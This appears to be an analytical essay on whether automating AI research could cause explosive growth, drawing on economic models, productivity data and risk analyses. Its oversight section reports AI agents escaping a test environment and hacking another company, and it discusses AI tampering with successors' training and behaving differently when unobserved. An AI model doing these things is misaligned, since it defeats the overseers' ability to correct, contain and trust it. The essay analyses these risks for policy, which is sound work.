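In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model when these loops would overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In their simplest simulation, AI takes over all software research and 5% of the work everywhere else, and output becomes infinite within six years. In their column on the same work, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, they calculate that if AI automated every sector equally, taking over 13% of tasks would make growth explosive, and 8% would be enough to double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in chip research counts about ten times as much as automating one in making ordinary goods, because research on chips has run into diminishing returns more slowly than other research.

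Thirteen percent is a surprisingly low figure, and it depends on the assumption in Davidson and colleagues' basic model that plentiful AI work can always make up for scarce human work, so no task holds back the rest. They acknowledge this assumption, and also note that an economy just past the threshold might take many decades to explode. They think that bottlenecks matter in practice, but that AI could still overcome them by taking over new tasks fast enough.

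### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a hundred years of technological progress, at the average pace of the last century, in less than ten. They illustrate this by compressing the years from 1925 to 2025 into a decade. In this compressed timeline, people first fly nonstop across the Pacific in late 1925 and walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The first atomic bomb falls three months after the Manhattan Project begins, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a different and much riskier decision.

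To keep up with technology, the economy would have to grow at a rate no large country has ever sustained. At 2% a year, output rises about 7.2-fold in a century (1.02^100 ≈ 7.24). To rise that much in ten years, it would have to grow about 22% a year (7.24^(1/10) ≈ 1.22), doubling every three and a half years. China grew at roughly 10% a year in its fastest decades, when it could copy technology from richer countries.

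MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fitting a century of technological progress into a decade would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold. They raise this to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. In their conservative scenario, AI's research effort first matches that of all human researchers and then grows fivefold a year, making it about ten million times larger after ten years. This scenario requires continued growth in the number of chips and the efficiency of AI, but no software feedback loop, so someone can reject an intelligence explosion and still expect a century of progress in a decade.

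The weaker part of their argument is how they add up progress in different fields. They say the world could make a century of progress even if medicine or particle physics stood still, as long as mathematics, computer science and simulation advanced far enough. That is true of an average, but a hundred years of mathematical progress in a decade wouldn't build houses or look after the elderly. Living standards depend less on the average than on whether rapid progress in some fields makes up for slow progress in others.

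### Weak links

Charles Jones, whose equation researchers now apply to AI, accepts in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that automating intelligence may well make growth accelerate, but he expects "weak links" to slow the acceleration. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody who uses one is 100 million times more productive. The computer does the calculation instantly, but a person still has to decide what to calculate.

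This view has some historical support. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, as Timothy Taylor notes in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). Electricity, antibiotics and the internet changed how people lived but not the long-run growth rate. Many of these inventions also automated parts of research, so AI isn't new in that respect. But none of them replaced researchers altogether, so we can't infer from the past 150 years how AI that did so would affect growth.

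Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate what would happen if AI did some share of the economy's work with infinite productivity and nothing else changed. If s is that share, output grows by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here σ is again the elasticity of substitution, but between tasks across the whole economy. When σ is low, having plenty of one thing compensates poorly for a shortage of another. When σ is 0.5, the formula is Amdahl's law. The table applies the formula to several shares of output, including software, which is about 2% of the US economy, and cognitive labour, which Jones and Tonetti put at about a third.

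| Work that AI does with infinite productivity | Output if σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| 33% (cognitive labour) | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 100 times | 1,000,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a value of 0.3 for the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At that value, AI would have to do 99% of the economy's work infinitely well to raise output by as much as a century of 2% growth. At 0.75, it would have to do a little under half. People who agree completely about what AI will be able to do can therefore still disagree about whether it will make the world slightly richer or change it beyond recognition.

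The formula understates the gain because it treats the people AI replaces as idle. If former accountants and programmers moved into construction or nursing, they would strengthen the remaining links. The formula also leaves out the research AI could do to improve those links, such as designing robots.

Jones and Tonetti allow for some of this in a fuller model, in which automation produces ideas and ideas lead to more automation. If machines keep improving at their historical rate across private business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. These results are preliminary and rest partly on asking ChatGPT which tasks businesses automated in the past, which Jones and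 Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". Neither simulation includes an AI workforce that suddenly grows a thousandfold.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that experts' economic forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. More measurements of AI's abilities may therefore do little to settle the argument about economic growth.

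### Adoption, experiments and factories

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect slow change, but because of how organisations work. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* treats AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, so they expect it to be very important. They distinguish progress in AI from building useful products, and both from adopting those products and reorganising work around them, which is slower. Factory owners gained little at first when they replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers. In medicine and other fields where mistakes can kill people, Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety rules to slow adoption further, with good reason.

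This is a persuasive account of hospitals and government offices, but it applies less well to a new company built around AI. Anthropic says that a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of 1,000 with today's models, and that further gains could raise this to 10,000 or more. Such companies could take business from slower ones without waiting for them to change. Slow adoption elsewhere also wouldn't stop the self-improvement loop, since AI companies use their newest models at once, so AI could become superhuman while most workplaces look much as they do now.

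Some delays would remain even if every organisation wanted to move quickly. In Anthropic's examples, more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use or bring an election forward. But progress can still be fast despite a long delay. Suppose a new drug needs four years of laboratory work and six years of human trials. If AI did the laboratory work instantly, patients would still wait six years for the first drug. But AI could also propose fifty times as many promising drugs as people do today. If hospitals could run enough trials at the same time, many more drugs would reach patients every year after those first six.

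MacAskill and Moorhouse add that AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human thought on designing the most informative experiments, and sometimes use simulations instead. This would help most where researchers currently waste many experiments. It would help less where simulations are poor, because an AI can't learn how a cell behaves from a bad model of it.

Industrial growth would face a similar problem at the start. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an "industrial explosion" once robots can make robots, mine materials and build power plants with little human labour, but people would have to build the first generation. If the number of robots doubled every year, an initial 100,000 would become about 100 million in ten years. Growth at this constant rate would look unimpressive for the first few years before transforming the economy towards the end of the decade.

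An intelligence explosion could bring enormous benefits even if its economic effects were slow. Chan and colleagues think it could bring medical cures forward by years or decades, along with technologies such as assembling materials atom by atom. Economic output is a poor measure of such gains, because a cure that arrives ten years early saves people who would have died in the meantime, whether or not it adds much to output. Taylor suggests that better health may matter more to people than anything AI does for growth.

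### What the economy shows so far

AI's largest measured effect on the US economy comes from spending on AI rather than from using it. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that building data centres has raised US output by about 0.3%. The effect is small because companies import most of the equipment. The total rises to about 0.6% when it includes the effect of the stock-market boom, which has made shareholders richer and more willing to spend. Both figures cover the whole boom so far and exclude any productivity gains. The spending would have raised output for a while even if AI turned out to be useless.

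Furman believes productivity gains are beginning to appear but calls the signs "debatable and not large". In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and colleagues think the recent improvement in US productivity probably has causes that predate generative AI. They also found that AI use is growing rapidly among consumers and firms, but most firms still use it little or not at all.

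In 2021 the economist William Nordhaus published tests for whether an economic singularity was approaching. If one were, productivity growth should be speeding up, for example, and capital should be taking a growing share of income as machines replace workers. Most of the tests were negative, and Nordhaus concluded that a singularity wasn't near.

Recent figures still don't show one. Output per hour of work grew by about 2.5% in the year to March 2026, but CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that a broader measure of productivity, which excludes gains from working people and equipment harder, grew by only 0.07%. Capital's share of income in US private business looks more like what Nordhaus was watching for. In Jones and Tonetti's data, it rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023. At that pace it would take about another 150 years to reach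 100%, and nearly all of the rise came before companies were using language models.

These tests can show whether AI has already transformed the economy, but they give little warning beforehand. The productivity figures end before the strongest models of 2026 came out, and a feedback loop inside a few companies won't show up in official statistics until its products spread. In Davidson and colleagues' fastest simulation, the whole process takes less time than it can take to build a power plant.

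### Threats that spread faster than defences

Jones points out that the weak links that delay the benefits of AI may also speed up the harm. Production requires every link to hold, so breaking one can stop it altogether. By the calculation above, AI that is superhuman only at writing software would add about 1% or 2% to output, but a criminal could still use it to attack the financial system or a laboratory that stores dangerous viruses.

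Chan and colleagues worry that AI could speed up some threats more than the defences against them. AI could help people design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by copying itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, transport it and inject it into one person at a time. Suppose a dangerous new virus appears once every ten years and vaccinating enough people takes a year. The population is then unprotected for a tenth of the time. If such viruses appeared three times as often and vaccination took just as long, it would be unprotected for about 30% of the time. If they appeared ten times as often, a new virus would arrive each year, just as vaccination against the last one finished.

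This risk rises steadily with speed and has no threshold, so it can arise without an intelligence explosion. Governments can reduce it in advance, for instance by funding better medical countermeasures, as Chan and colleagues recommend. The risk depends heavily on whether AI that can help design viruses arrives before good safeguards against misuse.

In computing, defence might keep pace with attack because AI can speed up both, but even there people can slow the defence. In its first weeks, a project that used Anthropic's Mythos Preview to search important software for weaknesses found more than ten thousand serious ones, and Anthropic reports that patching them had become harder than finding them. The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe makes this worse, because attackers don't have to do the testing that a hospital must do before it installs an update.

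### Losing oversight of AI research

As people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice mistakes and may lose the skill to recognise them. Chan and colleagues think this severely increases the risk of losing control of AI. The shift has already begun in a mild form. Anthropic says its models now produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck, and it uses an automated reviewer to look for errors. Reviewing AI with AI saves time, but it works badly if both systems have the same blind spots or if the reviewer itself is flawed.

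Flaws could also pass from one AI system to the next. An AI with goals its developers didn't intend could tamper with the training of its successors, and Ord notes that a single such system might corrupt every later one. AI agents have already acted outside their limits. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into another company's systems.

Suppose each generation of AI has a 5% chance of acquiring a serious flaw that nobody notices and all its successors inherit. The chance that such a flaw is present is about 19% after four generations and 64% after twenty. The risk is the same whether twenty generations take two years or ten, as long as people check each one equally well, but they would probably check less well at the faster pace. Ord adds that if each new model is much better than the last, society has less chance to learn from the mistakes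 of moderately powerful ones.

The most hopeful of Chan and colleagues' counterpoints is that AI could also do safety research. A company with millions of automated researchers could assign most of them to finding flaws, far more than work on the problem today. But their work would be harder to check than work on making a program faster, because a system that behaves well in every test may still behave badly when nobody is testing it. Ord therefore expects self-improvement to speed up the work that creates risk more than the work that reduces it. A company could partly correct for this by slowing down, if it was willing to let competitors pass it.

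### Small leads and checks on power

Laws, courts, rival companies and foreign armies can restrain a powerful group only if it can't easily outwit or outpace them. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could give a group that ability by turning a modest lead into a decisive one, both between countries and within them. A government might use its lead to disable a rival country's computer systems. A company or faction with secret access to the best AI might use it to manipulate important officials.

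Suppose one developer is four months ahead of another. If software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, the pace from which Chan and colleagues start their calculation, the leader's software is about 1.9 times as efficient as its rival's. If both developers progressed twice as fast and stayed four months apart, the leader's software would be 3.4 times as efficient. At five times the original pace it would be about 22 times as efficient, and at ten times the pace almost 500 times. A speed-up like the one METR measured at Anthropic therefore makes a short lead more valuable but hardly decisive, whereas an intelligence explosion might make it decisive.

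A leader with 500 times as much AI labour would still need factories to make weapons, so its advantage would show first in hacking, persuasion and research. The rival might steal the leader's model, or copy its methods once they became known. But a rival without the leader's AI would progress more slowly, so the four months could become much longer.

Chan and colleagues say that AI's uneven abilities may give society more time, because AI could become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman at everything. That would delay the most extreme outcomes. But hacking is one of the fields where a lead could be most useful, so superhuman hacking alone might be enough to upset the balance of power between two countries.

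They also expect the spread of AI to help preserve checks on power. If many countries and companies have similar systems, none can easily dominate the others. But the spread also gives more people the means to design a virus or attack a bank. Policies that keep dangerous AI in a few hands reduce the risk of criminal misuse but increase the risk that the few who control it will abuse it. Slowing AI down would give governments more time to choose between these risks, but they would still have to choose.

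### What would follow without a full explosion

Several of these changes depend on what AI can do and hardly at all on how quickly it gains those abilities. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials willing to carry out orders. Chan and colleagues note that automating this work would reduce the number of people whose cooperation a would-be dictator needs. Such automation could come from thirty years of ordinary progress. The slower pace would give legislatures time to forbid it, but they would still have to pass the laws.

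Other effects would begin once AI progress became a few times faster. On METR's recent trend, the length of tasks AI can complete grows about tenfold a year, so it would grow about a hundredfold in the two years a legislature might take to pass a law. If the trend ran twice as fast, it would grow about ten-thousandfold in that time, and the law might regulate systems that nobody used any more. Anthropic expects AI to transform office work and government services even if people still choose the direction of AI research. It also warns that the same systems would let a state watch its whole population or tailor propaganda to each citizen.

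Fear of an intelligence explosion could be dangerous even if none came. Chan and colleagues warn that a country might threaten or attack a rival that seemed about to gain a decisive lead. The attacking country's leaders could act merely because they believed an explosion was close, and they would have less information about their rival than METR had about Anthropic.
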